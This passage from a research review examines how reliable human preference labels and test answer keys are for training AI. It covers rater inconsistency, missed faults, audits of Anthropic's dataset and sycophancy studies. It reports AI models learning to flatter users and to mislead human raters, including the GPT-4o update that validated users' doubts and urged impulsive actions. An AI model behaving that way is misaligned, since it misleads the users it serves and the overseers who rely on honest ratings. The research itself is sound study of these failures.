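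| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but has not made up his or her mind | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content fell into the first category. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but the reasoning is partly circular, because one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that sorting the cases required interpretation and that a non-attitude can look like a very unstable opinion.

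The 44 cases also cannot show how common such swings are, because the selection left out everyone who gave similar scores. In an earlier check without that filter, Kirk and colleagues found 44 other cases, in the opening turns of conversations, where different models happened to give a participant the same answer. The median difference between the scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. One participant scored three identical greetings 97, 93 and 97.

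But nearly all of those participants saw the identical answers together and could line up the sliders, so the check is weak evidence of whether they would give the same score another day. Ghafouri and colleagues describe their cases as scores from different occasions, but these answers may also have been rated side by side. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and several of the published examples are replies from the middle of a conversation. Some examples also include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that the participant never moved that slider, so at least some of the 25 "non-attitudes" could be unfinished ratings.

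A real change in a rater's scores can leave the preference label the same. Someone who scores two answers 60 and 40 one day and 80 and 55 the next has raised both by at least 15 points but still prefers the first. If the scores were 61 and 60, a much smaller shift could reverse the preference. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating answers within 5 to 10 points of each other as tied.

### Wording or inattention

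Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. On these pairs, the two scores a person gave differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In one pair, both prompts were requests for a way to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that it varied with content and wording. They cite these results against inattention, which is a simpler explanation than unstable opinions, since a tired rater who drags the slider without reading will also produce large differences between ratings of the same item.

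Attention checks catch raters who are careless throughout, but not those who stop paying attention for a few prompts. The link with content in PRISM is also weak evidence against inattention, since people have little reason to read a greeting closely. The PluriHarms results are stronger evidence. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The average score also fell from 80 for one reactor prompt to 65 for the other, which random lapses would not produce.

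The wording therefore mattered, but the two requests may not be equivalent. One includes an instruction to ignore alarms, while the other is about maximising power output and could sound more like engineering. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and a careful rater might disagree.

### Consistency and leniency about harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters judged the PluriHarms prompts to be less harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases harm judgments towards leniency rather than averaging out.

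This analysis measures inconsistency differently, without repeating any items. Language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, the researchers then divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of their scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm will look consistent. A rater who gives 20 to a question about avoiding risks and 90 to a request for methods will look inconsistent, and will also have a lower average score, because they make finer distinctions. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how finely raters distinguish between prompts rather than how stable their judgments are.

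According to the paper, removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its simulation drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or about 19%.

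Both shares are probably higher than they would be for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline cases, where a small change in the raters can easily reverse a verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many reversals happen anyway, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

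### Building repeats into the work

Developers could measure self-consistency directly at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each person then repeats 100 items, which is enough to estimate a self-consistency of around 70% to within about 9 points. With 20 repeats, the paper's suggested minimum, the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to tell an average rater from a good one.

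Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking a rater's consistency without repeating any comparison, so the rater's memory of earlier answers affects the result less. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The check needs many sets of three outputs, because someone who flips a coin for each comparison will still pass on 75% of sets on average.

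## Faults in model answers that raters miss

Neither agreement nor self-consistency reveals errors that raters share. To find these errors, researchers need answers whose faults they already know.

In Anthropic's early preference data, crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead web links. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The researchers describe a dead link as probably one of the simplest lies to debunk, since a rater only has to click on it. A wrong date or drug dose takes more effort to check.

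### Planting a fault and counting who notices

To measure how often raters miss faults, researchers usually insert a fault into an answer, or pick an answer with a known fault, and count how many raters notice it. Researchers also need to know how often raters object to sound answers, because a rater who objects to every answer will catch every fault.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early test with summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. People wrote some of the summaries to contain important but subtle flaws. Labelers working alone spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time, and labelers who also saw eight model-written critiques spotted it 45% of the time. The material was not difficult, and a summary took only about ten minutes to evaluate. But these writers were trying to mislead the labelers, so a model's ordinary mistakes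 may be easier to spot.

*EduPanel* (2026) found a similar result with experts, who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those that were three points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off.

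Suppose experts with these rates review 1,000 ratings, of which 100 are wrong. They will object to 44 wrong ratings and 90 correct ones, and accept the other 56 wrong ones. About 6.5% of the ratings they accept will be wrong, compared with 10% of all ratings before the review, but two thirds of their objections will be mistaken.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI reviewers, rather than people, could find them. The best system found 71, the worst 30, and all the systems together 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Human raters may also miss omissions, because an omission leaves no false sentence to notice. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the planted errors may differ from the mix that occurs naturally in real papers.

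### Assertive answers

In 2023, Hosking and Blunsom tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave several models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer was that it didn't know much about it, with a suggestion to ask a friend. Its assertive answer began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

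Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained factual errors, with instructions to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers labelled 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Largest share the crowdworkers could have caught |
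|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowdworkers' rate divided by the researchers' rate. This is the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, assuming that the researchers were right and that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. If some of those were false alarms, the crowdworkers caught a smaller share.

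Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They also missed many misrepresentations of information from the user's request, marking this fault in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. A lack of outside knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the request contained the correct information. The complexity of the language mattered less than assertiveness. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of answers in technical language and 5.1% of those in simple language.

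The researchers' rates are imprecise because the published percentages imply only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone. The 95% ranges are about 15% to 37% for assertive answers and 6% to 25% for cautious ones, so the higher error rate for assertive answers may be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is too large to be chance. Hosking and Blunsom acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

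Individual crowdworkers may have noticed more than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, the researchers combined four people's labels by majority vote and counted a tie as half an error. If each person independently notices 20% of errors, this method counts only about 10%.

In that earlier experiment, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different question to check that people were paying attention. People rated it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time, so carelessness is not the main reason they missed faults. But they also marked these mismatched answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be accurate. Hosking and Blunsom suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of specific faults.

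In the same experiment, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64. The researchers call this good, but it includes agreement between people who missed the same error.

### Bugs in code

Programmers can miss faults even with plenty of time and the right tools. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes per item, and could run the code and consult manuals.

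The contractors caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise answers. The bugs were not easy for models, since the people who planted them had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. However, OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

In one example from "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location starts with those characters, so it would also open a file in a folder called "/safedir2". A reviewer who tried a few ordinary file names would see the function work correctly and could miss the bug, which CriticGPT pointed out.

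Contractors wrote much more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews contained fewer invented or trivial problems than those CriticGPT wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

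A second opinion alone would therefore have made the original ratings look more reliable than they were. But the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it is not the error rate for all "flawless" ratings. Some contractors may also have accepted faults that CriticGPT invented.

These experiments used models far weaker than today's best, so the results are better evidence of how raters miss faults than of how many they miss now. Code review has also changed. OpenAI has since reported that an AI reviewer automatically checks every code change proposed within the company.

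### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than tell the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices.

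Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. The raters in this dataset had written the user messages themselves, so they may have been rewarding agreement with their own views.

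The researchers then tested whether people would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write one paragraph refuting each and another defending it. To make the false paragraphs as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to choose the best. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up.

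People usually preferred the truthful paragraph, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the claim being true. The easiest level included "vaccines are dangerous", and the hardest included "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational". The latter is false, though it sounds plausible, because the square root of two multiplied by itself is two.

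The crowdworkers had not expressed the false beliefs themselves, so the experiment measured how well they resisted persuasion, not how they responded to flattery. Users who already held the belief might have chosen the false paragraph more often. Some of the answer key is also doubtful. One supposed misconception is that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", although the company has existed since the 1960s. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

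The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences, had similar weaknesses. It scored the false paragraph above a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the truthful answer explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but for the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph still won 45% of the time. The 45% is the better measure of how well the model separated true answers from false ones, because the 95% partly reflects higher scores for full answers than for single sentences.

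Later research has studied the models more than the raters. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for not evaluating how people perceive sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. This is consistent with human ratings contributing to sycophancy, but it does not isolate their effect, because the further training also included example answers to imitate.

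### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's increased sycophancy partly to users' ratings. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

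OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none was specifically for sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

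Users' approval was thus part of both the training and the test. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well in the test. Even sincere ratings can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell at once whether the answer is encouraging, but may not find out for months whether it was right.

### When a model agrees with the crowd

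*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ratings can match the average human rating better than most individual people's ratings do. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants help people stay in control of their own decisions. It covers six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user.

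The researchers had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 answers, with about five people rating each one. OpenAI's o3 model rated the same answers. o3 agreed with the average human score more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583) than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the other raters of the same answer (0.320).

This does not show that o3 was right, because a consistent model can match the average better than a typical person does even when the average is wrong. Suppose six people each have an 80% chance of accepting a fluent but false answer. Each person will agree with the majority of the other five about 77% of the time. A model that always accepts such answers will agree with the majority of any five of these people 94% of the time and be wrong every time.

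Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When they inspected disagreements between the crowdworkers and the model, they tended to side with the model, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have had too little knowledge or time. But the researchers had also designed the test, and some of its criteria are open to dispute. For example, an assistant loses seven of ten points if it gives the answer to a student who asked only for guidance, though another teacher might penalise this less.

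### Knowledge, time and style

Raters need enough knowledge to recognise or suspect a fault. Some of OpenAI's code reviewers, though experienced programmers, did not know the Python libraries that the code used. Being able to look things up helps only if a rater thinks to do so, and a confidently worded answer gives them little reason to.

Raters also miss faults because they often have very little time. Hosking and Blunsom paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair, which is not long enough to look up every claim in both answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people working under time limits approved more wrong answers after a model had been trained on human preferences.

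More time does not guarantee a thorough review, however. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent 50 minutes on a typical item and still missed bugs. The researchers thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments than the models. They ranked lack of knowledge second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

Faults are harder to spot in long, fluent answers, because they contain more to check and give a better impression. Hosking and Blunsom found that people gave higher ratings to longer answers until repetition became a problem. They also cite Kabir and colleagues, who found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to their wordy, chatty style.

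## Audits that count wrong preference labels

Tests with planted faults show what raters can miss, but they don't measure how many labels are wrong in the data that developers train on. To find out, researchers have checked labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset. Its training set has about 161,000 comparisons, too many for a research team to rate again, so two audits used models to pick out suspect labels and then examined some of them more closely.

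### A vote by eight reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, scored every pair with eight of the top reward models on RewardBench, a public ranking. A reward model supported a label if it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The last column of the table shows the results expected if all eight models guessed at random.

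| Reward models that supported the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All labels | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% | 63.3% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% | 0.4% |

Yeh and colleagues combine the first two rows and conclude that over 25% of the dataset has low or no agreement with the reward models. The 7.1% of labels that none of the eight models support are much better evidence of error than the 18.7% that one to three support. If the models couldn't distinguish two answers and guessed at random, all eight would go against the label only once in 256 times, so guessing cannot explain the 7.1%. But one to three of them would support the label 36% of the time, even if it were sound, so guessing on about half of the pairs would be enough to produce the entire 18.7%.

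The eight votes are not independent. Seven of the reward models build on Llama or Mistral language models, and at least six were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, so they will sometimes make the same mistake or favor the same response when the choice is close. At least five were also trained on the Anthropic data they were checking, so they may share the original raters' systematic mistakes.

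### What three people found in 160 pairs

To find the reasons behind the votes, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row of the table, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three people rated each pair again and explained their choices. Like Anthropic's raters, they could prefer either answer, but they could also call both good or both bad.

The new raters' majority supported a label more often when more reward models supported it. In each group, the three raters gave three different verdicts on fewer than 10% of the pairs. Their chance-corrected agreement was still only fair to moderate. It was higher for harmlessness, probably because they often agreed that both answers were bad.

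The researchers then used the raters' notes to trace the unreliable cases to six sources:

| Source of unreliability | All eight models and the new raters opposed the label | New raters called both answers bad | New raters disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling: the rejected answer is clearly better | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective request: the best answer depends on the user's tastes | 6% | 0% | 28% |
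| Different criteria: for example, a direct answer or a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds: raters see the same fault but differ on how serious it is | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% for mislabelling covers only pairs whose label all eight reward models rejected and most of the new raters opposed. The percentages in that column fit a total of 33 pairs, 21 of them mislabelled. Since the researchers sampled 40 unanimous rejections, about half of the sample was clearly mislabelled. If that holds for all the unanimous rejections, the mislabelled pairs among them make up roughly 4% of the dataset, with a 95% range of about 3% to 5%. The total for the dataset is probably higher, because labels that the models did not unanimously reject can be wrong too.

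Even in the clear cases, whether a label is wrong depends on what the rater was supposed to judge. The new raters considered helpfulness and harmlessness together, whereas Anthropic had collected judgments of each in separate conversations. In one pair that the paper lists as mislabelled, a user who is tying someone up asks whether kicking the man in the face would make him fight less. The chosen answer is a ramble about aliens and building a spaceship, while the rejected one is that a kick would probably provoke him.

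Yeh and colleagues consider the rejected answer better because it is concise and discourages a fight, while the chosen one is made up. But if the pair comes from the harmlessness conversations, as its topic suggests, the original rater only had to decide which answer was more harmful. The chosen answer is useless nonsense about aliens, but it may well be less harmful than the rejected one.

Another listed mistake is closer to a matter of opinion. A user asks how to organise a funeral after a friend has lost a relative. The chosen answer recommends contacting a funeral service, and the rejected one suggests first finding out what the friend wants. The rejected answer is more considerate, but someone could reasonably prefer the chosen one for its directness.

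### Labels that clash with their neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that conflict with the labels on similar prompts. For each training pair, these Google researchers found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed the conversation and both answers to Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, and recorded the probability it gave to the human's choice. They then repeated this 15 times, each time adding one of the neighbouring pairs and its label as an example. The effect of one neighbour is

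change = log P(human's choice, with the example) − log P(human's choice, without it)

A negative change means the neighbour's label makes the human's choice look less likely. The researchers averaged the 15 changes for each label, compared that average with those of the label's neighbours, and flagged the 8,500 most extreme labels, about 5.3% of the total.

The audit flagged labels with very low or very high scores. Labels with very low scores look ordinary until the model has seen how people labelled similar pairs. Labels with very high scores look improbable from the start, so an example tends to make them look somewhat less improbable.

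Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was objectively wrong. Its instructions excluded toss-ups and cases where both answers were poor.

For example, Gemini judged that the label was wrong on a pair from the test split in which a user who has had a few drinks claims to be fit to drive. The chosen answer suggests trying to drive before leaving, as a test. The rejected answer advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call an Uber. Few people would disagree with Gemini's judgment. In the neighbouring pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the rater chose a plain refusal.

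Gemini marked 32.4% of the flagged labels in the training data as wrong, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 random labels. In the test split, the rates were 31.5% and 18.4%. Flagged labels were therefore roughly twice as likely as random ones to be marked wrong, although most were not.

The rates for random labels are the better guide to the whole dataset. If Gemini would judge 14.9% of all training labels wrong, that is about 24,000 labels, of which the flagged group contains only 2,750. In a smaller comparison, Gemini faulted 12.0% of labels that the method had never flagged and 19.7% of a random sample of 350. Gemini's estimate for the dataset is therefore between about 15% and 20%, before correcting for its own mistakes.

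Song and colleagues also audited the top helpfulness scores in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They looked for answers with the maximum score of 4 that made other top-rated answers less predictable, and paired each with a similar answer that scored 0 or 1. Gemini found a real contradiction in 18 of 70 such pairs, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs. In one case, a user had asked for research on road-reporting systems. An answer that listed sources the researchers could not verify scored 4, while a similar answer with unverifiable statistics scored 1. Only one rater seems to have noticed the fault that the two answers shared.

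### One judge, two judges or three

Gemini found 191 wrong labels among the flagged test pairs and their neighbours. Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges agreed on 118 wrong labels, and all three agreed on only 38. At least one other judge agreed with Gemini on only about half of its 191.

The error count thus falls by four fifths when all three judges, rather than one, must call a label wrong. If the same proportions held for random test labels, the 18.4% error rate would fall to about 11% if a majority had to agree and to less than 4% if all three did. This extrapolation is rough because the judges compared only flagged pairs, which are probably harder than average.

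Some of the difference comes from how strict the judges are. Gemini flagged the label as wrong in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Song and colleagues say the judges differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong.

But strictness alone can't explain the disagreement. If the judges differed only in strictness, the other two would have faulted every pair that Claude faulted, and all three would have agreed on about 87% of the pairs, but they agreed on 48%. Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68%, compared with 54% to 57% expected by chance, so kappa was about 0.3 at most. The judges therefore differed widely over which labels were wrong, not just how many. Random variation within each judge is probably a smaller factor, since Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs.

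The two audits also define errors differently. Song and colleagues count it as a mistake to choose an answer that asks unnecessary clarifying questions over a direct, helpful one. Yeh and colleagues treat the choice between a direct answer and a follow-up question as a difference in criteria, so a label that is wrong in the first audit could be a matter of taste in theirs. The earlier study of diverging preferences attributed most conflicts to such differences in criteria.

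Song and colleagues also asked three other language models which answer was better. These models disagreed with 73% to 83% of the labels that Gemini had found wrong, and with 87% to 95% of those that all three judges had found wrong. But they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. Either Gemini missed many errors, or models often reject sound labels in this difficult group. Over the whole test split, the models agreed with the human labels 61% to 65% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had (63%).

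### Retraining on corrected labels

Another way to test an audit is to train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. If the audit has found real errors, the second model should be better.

Song and colleagues first tracked a training run on the uncorrected data. Near the end, the model favoured the chosen answer in 71% of a sample of clean pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs whose labels Gemini had found wrong, although the training data included both. Those labels evidently conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data.

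The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B from scratch on several versions of the data. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that the test label marked as better.

| Training data | Original test labels | Test labels after Gemini's corrections | The 142 test labels that Gemini reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Pairs with labels that Gemini found wrong deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
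| All flagged pairs deleted, without using Gemini | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Wrong labels reversed, or deleted if both labels in a comparison were wrong | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

Correcting the labels raised accuracy on the original test labels by about half a point. A large gain was unlikely because the corrections affected only 2.4% of the training data. The size of the gain is uncertain. Another run on corrected labels, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%. When the researchers repeated the last part of training five times with each dataset, the average difference on the corrected test set was 0.15 points.

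The gains in the last column are larger, but that column covers only 142 pairs, so a gain of 3.5 points is five pairs. Repeated runs showed a consistent gain of 3.6 points on these pairs. However, Gemini decided both which training labels to correct and which test labels to reverse, so the gain mainly shows that a model can learn Gemini's standard. Accuracy on the original test labels is a fairer measure because Gemini did not influence them, but they contain the original raters' mistakes. By that measure, deleting every flagged pair worked as well as deleting only the labels that Gemini found wrong.

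In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference labels. On average, the models still disagreed with about 25% of the labels they had been trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models disagreed with it most strongly, and on 96% of the 500 where they agreed with it most strongly.

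Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a single reward model in the same way and reversed the 25% of labels that it rejected. They trained language models on the labels before and after this change, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of a model not trained on preferences. The win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% after the reversals. For OpenAI's Reddit summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. With about 4,000 test prompts, only the larger gain is well beyond sampling error.

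Xu and colleagues reversed 25% of the dataset's labels and conclude that they corrected more than they spoiled. If so, and if all labels matter equally, more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, which would be at least 12.5% of the dataset. The result does not imply that all 25% were wrong.

### Wrong labels or shared tastes

The win rate could also have risen even if no label was wrong. Suppose 75% of raters prefer direct answers, 25% prefer a clarifying question first, and everyone records their preference correctly. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to favour direct answers, so its scores will contradict a quarter of the labels. If researchers reverse those labels, every label will favour direct answers, and a language model trained on the data will give them more consistently. A judge who likes direct answers will then report an improvement, although the reversal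 corrected no errors and removed the minority's preference from the data.

This explanation requires the judge, Claude, to share the majority's taste; favouring other models' opinions would not be enough. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on GPT-4o's labels, its win rate was 49.2%, lower than with the original human labels. That makes a general bias towards AI labels less likely, but it does not show whether the labels were errors or minority tastes.

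In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They used a separate reward model to score the answers of the language models they trained. The table gives average scores for three of the datasets (higher is better).

| Treatment | Anthropic | HelpSteer2 | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.51 | 6.32 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 6.83 | 8.48 |
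| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 5.46 | 3.18 |
| Keep only the 6,000 or so most complex prompts | 6.72 | 6.52 | 7.03 |

Reversing labels is a stricter test of whether they were wrong than removing them, because reversing a correct label makes it wrong. Reversal helped on Anthropic's data but did considerable damage on the other two datasets, where removing the same labels had helped. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the rejected pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as greetings or requests for product descriptions without product data, and that some of the labels were correct. Removing such pairs can improve a dataset even if the raters made no mistakes.

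The last row shows that a gain from cleaning proves little about whether the labels were wrong. On Anthropic's data, selecting complex prompts without checking the labels achieved over half of the gain from removing suspect labels.

Reward models may also reward agreement with other reward models. In the 2024 audit, Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models rejected and removed the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported. Their language model's average score rose from 5.30 to 7.32. The score was slightly higher, at 7.40, when they instead reversed every label that fewer than four models supported. They had traced many unreliable labels to taste or to pairs of bad answers, so reversing all of these labels is unlikely to have corrected enough mistakes to explain the higher score. More likely, the reward model that scored the results ranked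 answers much as the eight in the audit did.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for preference data. Retraining can show that a cleaned dataset is more useful by some measure, but not how many of the removed labels were correct or how many wrong ones remain.

### Wrong answers to mathematics questions

Mathematics questions have correct answers to check against. For *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to pick out the mathematics questions in Anthropic's dataset, then drew 50 at random and checked the chosen answers by hand. More than 40% were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 30% to 55% for a sample of this size. The result applies only to mathematics, not to the advice and conversation that make up much of the dataset.

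Góral and colleagues describe this as an annotation error rate of about 40%, but they counted wrong answers. A wrong chosen answer doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label, since the rejected answer may be worse. In one of their examples, a user asked for the square root of 9. The chosen answer was 3.16 and the rejected answer was 3, so the label was wrong. In another, a user asked for the value of *z* if 23*z* + 3 = 10, which is about 0.30. The chosen answer was 0.7 and the rejected answer was about 2.6, so the label is defensible because the chosen answer is closer.

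A rater who always picked the correct answer when there was one would still choose many wrong answers if the models often failed. Suppose each answer to a mathematics question has a 63% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. Both answers will then be wrong in 40% of pairs, and the rater will have to choose a wrong answer in those pairs. The early models behind this dataset were poor at arithmetic, so such pairs may have been common.

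To count wrong labels, the researchers would also have had to check the rejected answers.

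## Wrong answers in standard test sets

The answer key of a standard test is easier to check than a set of preference labels, because most test questions should have one correct answer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was one of the early systematic counts of wrong answers. It showed that wrong labels were common in widely used test sets and could lead developers to pick the weaker of two models.

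### How researchers check an answer key

Checking every question in a large test takes a lot of work, so researchers often use models for a first pass. They give each question to several strong models and flag those where the models' answers differ from the answer key. People then re-examine the flagged questions and classify any faults. The key may be wrong, several options may be right, or the question may be too unclear to answer. Researchers can correct a wrong key, but they usually have to discard an unclear question.

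The faults they find this way are only a lower bound. If the models make the same mistake as the key, or all read an ambiguous question the way its writer did, nobody looks at it again. Estimating the total also requires a random sample of the questions that the models did not flag:

share faulty = (share flagged × fault rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × fault rate among unflagged)

Suppose that models flag 5% of the questions in a test and that 80% of the flagged questions are faulty. Those faulty questions make up 4% of the test. If 2% of the remaining questions are also faulty, the total is 5.9%, and checking only the flagged questions would miss about a third of the faults. Researchers can also check a random sample of the whole test by hand.

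### A hand check of MMLU

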